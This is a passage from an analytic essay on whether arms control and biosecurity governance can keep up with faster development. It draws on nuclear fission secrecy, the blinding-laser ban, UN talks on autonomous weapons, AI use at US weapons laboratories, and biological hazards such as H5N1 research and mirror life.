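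### Nuclear fission and Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first clear evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in New York, saw the danger almost at once. If a uranium nucleus released spare neutrons when it split, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

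In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team he expected to look for the neutrons, and raised the idea of not publishing such results. Enrico Fermi, who was studying the same question at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to delay his papers. The Paris team found the neutrons and published in *Nature* in March. When Szilard's colleagues sent a firm proposal at the end of that month, the team replied that it was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported similar work.

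Joliot-Curie's team published again on 22 April, estimating how many neutrons each fission released. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office that the new physics might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any in use.

Szilard knew of the hazard early enough, but he failed because he needed every capable laboratory to agree. He had about nine weeks between his first letter and the reply from Paris. If history had run ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, he would have had less than a week.

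Secrecy later had some effect. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement that would have helped others build a reactor. German physicists measured the same quantity, got a misleading result, and chose a more difficult design, though historians disagree about how much this held them back. But withholding papers can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

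Once published in the spring of 1939, the knowledge could not be withdrawn, but the spread of the bomb could still be limited because a country also needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which took enormous plants to make. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but even now only nine do. One reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which relies on inspectors being able to find and watch the places that handle nuclear material.

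So the large units, long lead times and heavy investment that Collingridge blamed for rigidity also made the bomb easier to control from outside. They make a country less willing to abandon its own programme, but they also let other countries detect the programme early and give them years to object. If AI made a weapon smaller, cheaper and quicker to build, its owner would find it easier to give up, but others would have more trouble finding it.

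### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of lasers designed to blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held expert meetings on them between 1989 and 1991. The United States opposed a ban for years. By 1995 it had a rifle-mounted laser close to production, and a Chinese company was offering a portable laser weapon at arms fairs.

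The American government changed its position in September 1995. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in July 1998.

The response therefore took nine years from the first proposal to the agreement, and nearly twelve until the ban took effect. That was just quick enough. If the lasers had reached the market twice as fast, they would have been on sale in about 1990, while the experts were still meeting. A ban would still have been possible after a few sales, but the negotiators would have faced armies that already owned the weapons and companies with orders to fill.

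The ban also required little of the countries that accepted it. Armies could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover accidental blindness from these lasers. It does not forbid making blinding lasers, and it provides for no inspections. Two of Collingridge's causes were weak here, because few other weapons depended on blinding lasers and no country feared that it would lose a war without them.

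### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The same forum, the CCW, held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. The United Nations defines these as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a legally binding agreement in 2026. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November that year, was the best remaining chance to begin negotiating one.

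Support was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft at the end.

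But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, tracks the wording day by day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

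The final text gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. Only after that will countries decide whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

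Even if the experts finish on time and countries choose a binding protocol, fourteen years will have passed since the first meeting. If ratification then takes as long as it did for blinding lasers, the rules will come into force in about 2031.

Armies continued to develop the weapons during the talks. Activists told ABC News, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that forces in some conflict zones had already used armed drones that can strike targets independently, but had not yet deployed them widely. In Ukraine, more than 200 companies develop or make drones that use AI, and soldiers can choose from 46 such products on a state marketplace, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). The products include modules that recognise targets or steer a drone over the last part of its flight. Some drones navigate without satellites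 by comparing the ground below with stored images. The defence ministry wants machine vision and AI on every drone at the front.

Most of these functions assist a human operator rather than replace one, but the line between the two is hard to draw. Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report is headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), but the person it quotes describes AI spotting a target from a kilometre away and marking it with a small square, which could still leave the decision to a human. An army could move from marking targets to attacking them by changing the software, without buying new drones.

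In the opinion article *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. When an enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot, a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful than one that cannot. A government at war is unlikely to give up that advantage while its opponent keeps it.

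Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters in Geneva, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." This pacing problem explains only part of the failure. The delegates rewrote the draft several times in one night, so they could work quickly when they wanted to. Russia and the United States did not want binding rules, and they would have had the same power to block them if drones had improved half as fast. The talks are therefore good evidence for the power problem but weaker evidence that AI made it worse. The clearest effect of speed is that two more years of talks now leave time for more deployment than they would have in the 1990s.

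The consensus rule also points to a gap in Collingridge's advice. Genus and Stirling report that he thought learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Such a veto keeps decisions small and reversible when it applies to building something. In Geneva, however, countries could veto restrictions on a technology that others were already building, so the veto protected the technology from correction.

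Countries that want a ban could negotiate without the others, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would cut the response time, but the treaty would not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons. Rivalry can also undo such an agreement. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine.

### How American weapons laboratories use AI

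Laboratories that design nuclear weapons began using commercial AI models for classified work in 2025. On 28 August, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American nuclear stockpile, announced that Los Alamos had launched OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that the machine had moved to a classified network earlier in the year, and mentions research on how plutonium ages. The NNSA also described more general uses in analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running its facilities.

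The three main weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have also built a prototype of a shared AI model. They keep their data in separate places, so they train the model by federated learning, in which one model learns from several collections of data without anyone bringing them together. Sandia Lab News describes the project as a pilot that went beyond its milestone.

Weapons research may suffer less from a shortage of data than other fields. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the laboratories can produce new data with detailed physical simulations, such as those of how materials degrade and the effects of weapons. An AI system trained on this data can learn only the physics that the simulations contain, so the laboratories still need experiments to check the system.

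According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), the NNSA said in June 2026 that its laboratories had developed Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle for flight tests, and had flown it successfully twice. The agency said they had developed it seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than conventional manufacturing methods would have allowed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes the laboratory's part as using AI to optimise the payload, along with modelling and simulation.

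This is the closest thing to a public measurement of faster development in the weapons laboratories, but it does not isolate the effect of AI, because the project also used supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency was also promoting its own programme. In addition, a test vehicle does not have to meet the standards of a weapon that must work after decades in storage.

An undated ASC Newsletter, from the NNSA's simulation programme, reports that a Sandia team cut the time for one kind of modelling on a warhead programme from six months to six weeks. The newsletter does not credit AI. In a hypothetical ten-year programme, a single saving of that size would shorten the total by about 4%. It would matter more if designers had to repeat the modelling for every change, because they could try four versions in the time that one used to take.

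Cheaper redesign should serve Collingridge's aim of making mistakes quick and cheap to correct. But he distinguished corrigibility from controllability. Genus and Stirling explain that controllability includes both how easily someone can fix a particular error and how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can steer a technology's whole direction. A laboratory that can redesign a vehicle in a seventh of the time can fix errors and build the next weapon sooner, but the public has no more say than before over whether it should build that weapon.

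Secrecy further reduces the public's say. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, argues that the laboratory's part in the Genesis Mission, the federal programme behind Aires Tide, deserves close public attention. The group cites the combination of classified data, experimental facilities and computing power that serves the nuclear stockpile. Outsiders can read official announcements of success, but they can't easily find out which projects failed or what the laboratories decided not to build.

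### Whether arms control can keep up with shorter design cycles

Suppose two countries need five years to negotiate a treaty, and each replaces a certain weapon with a new version every two years. The weapon would change twice during the talks. If new versions came seven times as fast, the speedup the NNSA reports for its test vehicle, it would change 17 times. A treaty that listed the permitted models would be useless before the countries signed it.

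Negotiators can avoid this by banning weapons by their purpose. The 1995 protocol covers any laser designed to blind people, including one that an AI system might design in 2030. But general wording lets governments argue about whether a new weapon falls under it. That argument is easy enough to settle for a laser with one function, but it may take as long as the negotiations did for a drone that can find, follow and attack a target with varying amounts of human help.

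Shorter development also reduces the warning that treaty members get when one of them cheats. Arms controllers use "breakout time" for the period between a decision to break the rules and possession of a usable weapon. If it is *B*, the time others take to detect the cheating is *D*, and the time they then need to respond is *R*, the agreement protects them only if

*B* ≥ *D* + *R*

Suppose a country needs 12 months for breakout, and other countries need 3 months to detect it and another 6 to respond. They would finish responding 3 months before the breakout was complete. If AI halved the breakout time to 6 months, but detection and response took as long as before, they would finish 3 months too late.

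AI might also shorten *D*, which is the best reply to the pessimists. Countries already watch one another with satellites, and a worldwide network of sensors listens for nuclear explosions. AI can examine far more of this data than human analysts can. If 10 of 10,000 large buildings hid a forbidden plant, and a program flagged 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it would pick out 9 real plants and about 100 innocent buildings. Analysts could then study these roughly 109 places closely in weeks.

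In the breakout example, though, cutting detection time from three months to one still leaves the other countries a month late. They would succeed only if they detected the cheating immediately, or if their governments also responded faster. Better detection gives governments more time to respond, but the talks in Geneva give little reason to expect them to respond quickly.

Detection will also improve more for some weapons than for others. A plant that makes material for bombs is easier to detect because it is large and uses specialised equipment. But two identical drones can carry different software, one requiring a human decision before it attacks and the other not, and satellites cannot tell them apart. An inspector would have to examine the code, and the owner could change it soon after the inspection. Investigators might learn more from records of how the drones behaved in battle, but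 those records exist only after the army has used the drones.

Better simulation can both help and hinder nuclear arms control. When the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories turned to computers and smaller experiments to maintain the existing weapons. If AI makes the laboratories more confident in the results, they have less reason to ask for new tests, which helps to preserve the moratorium. But tests are also among the easiest signs of a weapons programme for outsiders to detect, and a country that can learn more from simulation may run fewer tests. This matters because a weapon can be harder to monitor after it has been tested. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested MIRVs, neither could tell from a satellite photograph how many warheads a missile carried.

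Inspectors can go only where governments let them. In March 2020, the pandemic halted the visits that American and Russian inspectors made to each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The inspections had worked for nine years with ordinary equipment, and better software would not have restarted them.

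## Hazards that need no adoption: biotechnology

The harms Collingridge described came from wide use. One car did no noticeable damage in 1908, and neither did the first refrigerator to use CFCs. The damage grew with the number of users, so people had years to notice it, although by then they depended on the product. A dangerous organism could cause its full damage after one release, before anyone has adopted anything. Once published, a method for making one may be as hard to take back as the organism itself.

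### The point of no return

For hazards like these, control stops being feasible at the date *c*, when others can reproduce the hazard and nobody can withdraw it.

An influenza virus passed this point in 1977. It appeared in China and the Soviet Union and was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, so this one had probably been kept frozen since then, and many researchers suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world and kept circulating until 2009. Knowledge can pass the same point without an accident, as the physics of fission did in 1939.

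Entrenchment is a different obstacle because it makes control more expensive each year but still possible. A government that wanted to abolish cars would have to fight drivers, oil companies and car workers, but it would know where the cars were and could remove them with enough money and support. Industrialised countries did eventually end nearly all production of CFCs. An escaped pathogen would have no customers or investors to defend it, but people could not recall it however much they spent, and the point of no return can arrive within a day.

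If *c* falls at or near the first demonstration, the window of control is positive only when the warning comes before the discovery. Suppose scientists make a dangerous organism in year 0 and publish the method in year 1. A warning at the time of the experiment leaves one year to act if nothing escapes, while a warning ten years earlier leaves 11 years.

Many biological hazards are less extreme. A pathogen that spreads poorly may die out by itself, and a published method may require skills or equipment that few people have. The point of no return then comes later, and governments may be able to restrict the materials, as they did with enriched uranium.

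### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mostly through luck, since researchers seldom know a ball's colour until they have drawn it. He also argues that a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been discovered.

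Bostrom's main thought experiment starts in 1933, when Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary household materials instead of enriched uranium or plutonium. Nothing known in 1933 ruled this out. A government could not have guarded the materials, because every home would have contained them. Within a few years, somebody would have destroyed a city.

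Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause destruction even if they would suffer badly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not say that it is true.

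The number of people who are able to cause the harm matters a great deal. If *N* people can do so, and each independently has a probability *p* of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in ten million and nobody's motives change, the yearly chance is 0.01% with a thousand capable people, 1% with 100,000, and 63% with ten million.

One objection is that such people are much rarer than they would have to be for the argument to hold. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. But if 10,000 people a year have qualified for 25 years, they have lived through only about three million person-years since, leaving out everyone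 who qualified earlier. If *p* were one in ten million, there would be a 73% chance that none of them had attempted mass murder, so the record fits the dangerous value of *p* quite well.

The record so far mostly shows how difficult biological attacks are. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. Laboratory work depends on practical skill that people learn slowly and that papers often leave out. This barrier, which Bostrom's kitchen bomb example assumes away, still exists in biology, although better tools could lower it.

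The urn image is also misleading in one respect, because how dangerous an invention is depends on which other inventions already exist. A virus that could devastate a country without vaccines might cause only a manageable outbreak in a country that can make them in weeks. Bostrom discusses defences, but the image encourages readers to judge each invention by itself.

Bostrom's remedies have attracted more criticism than his diagnosis. He thinks that only far better preventive policing and far stronger global governance would protect a world that had drawn a black ball. His example of such policing is a device that everyone would wear so that the authorities could watch them continuously. Bostrom acknowledges that a government with that power could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. A critic can accept that the world is vulnerable and still think his remedies too dangerous to build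 in advance.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other scientists had found a simple way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

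In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. They left the most dangerous experiments on hold. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

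The guidelines came 23 months after the letter. They were in time because the scientists raised the alarm while only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and because the moratorium kept *c* from arriving during the discussions. If research had run ten times faster, the laboratories that respected the moratorium would still have waited, but any that ignored it could have done about 19 years' work at the actual pace in those 23 months.

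In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that used the new genetics, and the organisers of the Asilomar conference had left weapons off the agenda. The Asilomar case is also weak evidence that precautions prevent disasters, because the hazard turned out to be small. But it shows that researchers can stop promising work because of a hazard that nobody has demonstrated.

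### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had a similar result with a hybrid virus. Both teams had NIH funding.

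This was dual-use research, meaning that health officials could use the results to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but a malicious person might use them to make a dangerous virus. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in the research, which they extended to about a year.

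In February a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised papers and reversed its recommendation to withhold details, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board reversed itself partly because the danger looked smaller than early reports had suggested. Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it. There was also no system for giving the details only to the health officials and researchers who needed them, and by then many people had seen the manuscripts or heard the talks.

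The warning in this case came after the discovery, which left only the time between the experiment and its publication to act. A committee had to invent a system of restricted access in a few months and failed. Szilard had a similar problem with fission. No accident or attack is known to have followed from the two papers, so publishing them may have been the right decision, but starting the process after the result exists would leave a committee no better prepared for a more dangerous one. The American government later moved the decision to before the experiment, when there is no result to keep secret. It stopped funding some experiments of this kind in October 2014, and when it lifted the pause in December 2017, it required a special review before it would fund new ones.

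### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life. Chemists do make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

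In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might also evade the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists could not rule out fatal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, that funders refuse to pay for attempts, and that governments restrict a few of the steps towards creating one. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

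The first living mirror bacterium could be the point of no return even if it never left its laboratory. Its makers might design it to depend on nutrients found only there, but Adamala and colleagues expect that others could repeat the work without such safeguards. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could treat every soil and ocean. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to come before the first organism. They see little use in adaptive governance, which involves watching the technology and adjusting the rules, because few reliable signs would show when to act.

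Their conclusion is a problem for Collingridge's advice to choose options whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct, because trial and error cannot work where the first error may be irreversible. His advice still supports a ban, though, since a government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary.

Scientists still disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and an April 2026 feature in *MIT Technology Review* was titled *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Building a mirror bacterium would be the obvious test, but scientists can learn something more safely by studying how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

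### What followed the warning

Scientists responded quickly. In February 2025, a meeting took place at Asilomar, fifty years after the first Asilomar conference. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 scientists reported in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris followed in June.

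Governments and international bodies have mostly produced reports. In *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. In a strategy RAND published on 31 July, Kalra and colleagues urged the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, whatever it suspects others of doing, and to work with China on shared restraint. They also advised it to start on laws and treaties at once because these take so long. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether any major non-governmental funder will adopt a specific policy on mirror biology by the end of 2030, and whether American, EU or British agencies will bring it under their rules for dual-use research.

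Whether that is fast enough depends on how soon the hazard could arrive. Scientists usually estimate that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. If work on a mirror life treaty had started in December 2024 and took as long as the ban on blinding lasers, the treaty would take effect in late 2036. That would be two years too late on the shortest estimate and 18 years early on the longest.

A voluntary halt covers only people who agree with it. Kalra and colleagues suggest that others might go ahead because they reject the evidence of danger, believe they could contain the organism, or imagine it would make a controllable weapon. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that it may now be possible to detect mirror organisms. This would make a halt easier to enforce, but it would not reverse the spread of an organism that had already been released.

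### What made an early warning possible

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first warning against making mirror organisms to 1992. The European Union, the United States and China nevertheless funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The date *k* is as debatable here as it was for leaded petrol, because a few people saw the hazard 32 years before the *Science* article, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly enough to change what funders did.

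That analysis ran to about 300 pages and needed no new mechanism of harm. Biologists already knew that immune systems depend on molecular shape, and experiments had shown that mirror proteins often fail to provoke a normal response. Because most of the relevant biology was familiar, specialists could reason about mirror life before it existed. The danger of CFCs, by contrast, lay in chemistry that nobody connected with refrigerators for 46 years.

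It also helped that scientists must still solve several hard problems before they can make a mirror bacterium, and that specialists can name those problems. With Bostrom's hypothetical kitchen bomb, specialists could not have listed the remaining problems, because one surprising experiment would have completed the weapon.

Hardly anyone had much to lose, either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and helped to write the *Science* article, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that researchers had wanted to make mirror life mainly because it would be a wonderful technical feat. The scientists who had wanted to make it took part in the analysis and now oppose the project. Smith estimated that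 about ten people were working full-time on the risk.

These advantages may fade. Ireland reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned at the end of 2025 that other research could inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. If mirror molecules become successful drugs, companies will build factories for them and patients will rely on them. Governments that later wanted to restrict some of the supplies would face ordinary entrenchment, years before anyone had made a mirror organism.

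### Whether AI has shortened the lead time

The published estimates have barely changed. In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues wrote that the capability was probably at least a decade away. The Carnegie Endowment gave the same minimum in October 2025 but thought that the time "may well be shorter" with focus, money and technical innovation. In November 2026, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* still gave an estimate of ten to 30 years. Taken literally, this moves the earliest date from 2034 to 2036, but the range is too wide to show a two-year change in either direction.

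The stability of the range is weak evidence about AI's effect, because the estimates may not include it. Smith said in 2025 that most synthetic biologists estimated ten to 30 years, but he did not think this accounted for how much AI might speed up the work. He put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion and said that enough money could bring the date much closer. The geneticist George Church, another of the 38, thought it might happen within a couple of years.

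If AI made all the work ten times faster, work that now takes ten to 30 years would take roughly one to three. But if AI sped up everything except physical tasks, which take about 40% of biologists' time, the work would go at most 2.5 times faster and would still take at least four to 12 years. One to three years is too short for almost any treaty, while four to 12 would leave time for funders and national regulators who had already started to act.

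On 1 July 2026 Katarzyna Adamala, first author on the *Science* warning, announced SpudCell, a cell her team at the University of Minnesota had assembled from non-living ingredients. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) describe cells that feed, grow, divide and compete for food. They have the normal handedness and cannot make their own ribosomes, the structures that produce proteins, so they stop working after five to ten generations. Getting them to divide took a year of experiments. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who also signed the warning, calls the remaining steps towards a more complete cell "completely doable".

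Adamala and colleagues wanted most synthetic-cell research to continue, so their warning was not directed against SpudCell. But methods for building an ordinary cell might one day help someone build a mirror cell, so progress in this field could shorten the lead time. A new nonprofit organisation plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on synthetic cells over the next decade. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) lists AI and automation among the technologies that may advance the field. There is good reason to expect AI to shorten the lead time, but no clear measurement yet that it has.

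### Viruses designed by AI, and a repair to DNA screening

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete viral genomes designed by AI, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria. The models were trained on the DNA of many organisms, but their developers had left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. The researchers started from a small, well-studied virus and tested about 300 designs, of which 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses overcame resistance in bacteria that the natural virus could no longer infect, so the method might help doctors treat infections that antibiotics do not cure.

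A success rate of about 5% is impressive for whole genomes, but the team still had to make and test the designs in the laboratory to find the 16 that worked. Designing a virus that harms people would be a different problem. According to a National Academies report from earlier in 2025, summarised in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), AI models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

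The second development concerns the software that DNA manufacturers use to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. In 2023 researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins exposed a weakness in this software. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how they told governments and the software's makers in confidence, and how most of the makers improved their products. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs that the researchers judged most likely to be dangerous. The researchers published in October 2025 and left the most sensitive material with an independent body that decides who may see it.

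The H5N1 advisory board lacked this arrangement in 2012. The researchers found the hazard before anyone was known to have exploited it, and they controlled the date of publication, so they could delay *c* until most of the repair was done. The response took about two years. It helped that the safeguard was software, which a few suppliers could update without any action by the public. Better software has no effect at a company that does not screen its orders, and 3% of the most worrying designs still got through.

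### Whether AI makes biological risk worse first

Some people argue that the world should build superintelligent AI quickly because it could protect humanity from engineered pandemics. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the danger will rise before any such protection arrives. Its argument does not rely on a chatbot helping a terrorist:

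1. At present nobody can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because the science does not exist.
2. AI speeds up biology in general, including the knowledge that such a pathogen would require.
3. Scientists cannot advance biology while remaining ignorant of only the dangerous parts.
4. So the ability will arrive sooner, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons.

If humanity would have reached this ability within a hundred years without AI, and AI fits a century of research into a decade, the ability arrives by 2036. The post concedes that the world of 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than the world of 2126 without it. But people would have less time between the day when leading scientists foresee a danger and the day when somebody can cause it in a garage. If that interval would have been 20 years, a tenfold speed-up cuts it to two years, about as long as Asilomar's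 response or the screening repair took.

The third step is the most doubtful. General knowledge spills over, but mirror life shows that researchers can sometimes decline to make a particular organism while continuing the research around it. Every laboratory capable of making the organism has to refuse, and this gets harder to sustain as the surrounding knowledge grows and the final step of making the organism gets easier.

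Readers of the post also disputed the first step. One suspected that some states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but have had no reason to want one. If so, the danger depends less on new science than on whether groups with different motives acquire this existing ability. AI could increase *N*, the number of capable people, by teaching existing skills, which makes refusals by AI models more important than the post acknowledges.

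Another reader complained that the post imagines biology speeding up but not the means of managing it. The reader's example was Mythos, an AI model that can find security flaws in software. If defenders get it first, they can repair the flaws before attackers use them. The screening study is a small success of this kind in biology. But a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed, and people have to agree to take it. Better design tools would shorten only the first step. Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could protect whole ecosystems from mirror bacteria.

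The post argues that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant, because the ability to cause extinction rises from zero to above zero in any case. This goes too far, since good air filtration or early detection could prevent someone who can make a pathogen from killing everyone with it. Faster research might also shorten the dangerous period when many people can make such a pathogen but good defences do not yet exist. The post's argument about the order of events is stronger. If the weapon needs only a design and a laboratory while the defence needs new equipment in every building, an equal speed-up in research helps the attacker first.

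The same reader who doubted the first step also thought that the argument proves too much. The reader guessed that the internet has at least quadrupled the risk from malicious research by making knowledge, equipment and like-minded people easier to find, and pointed out that nobody concludes the world should have shut it down in 1995. The comparison is a fair test of consistency, but an invention can raise a risk and still be worth having, and the post is mainly a rebuttal of the claim that faster AI *lowers* biological risk.

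The most constructive reply was that societies can steer AI as well as speed it up or slow it down. Developers could collect data and train models for defensive uses, such as spotting new hazards or early signs of dangerous work. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* proposes something similar, with AI monitoring early-stage research for worrying trends. The reader who made this reply thought it would gain a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount, and admitted that better surveillance is frightening in its own way, much as critics had said of Bostrom's wearable device. Cleaner indoor air and tests of sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, which another reader wanted after COVID-19, avoid that problem because they do not involve watching individuals. They also do not require knowing in advance which pathogen is coming.

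## How to act before a hazard is known

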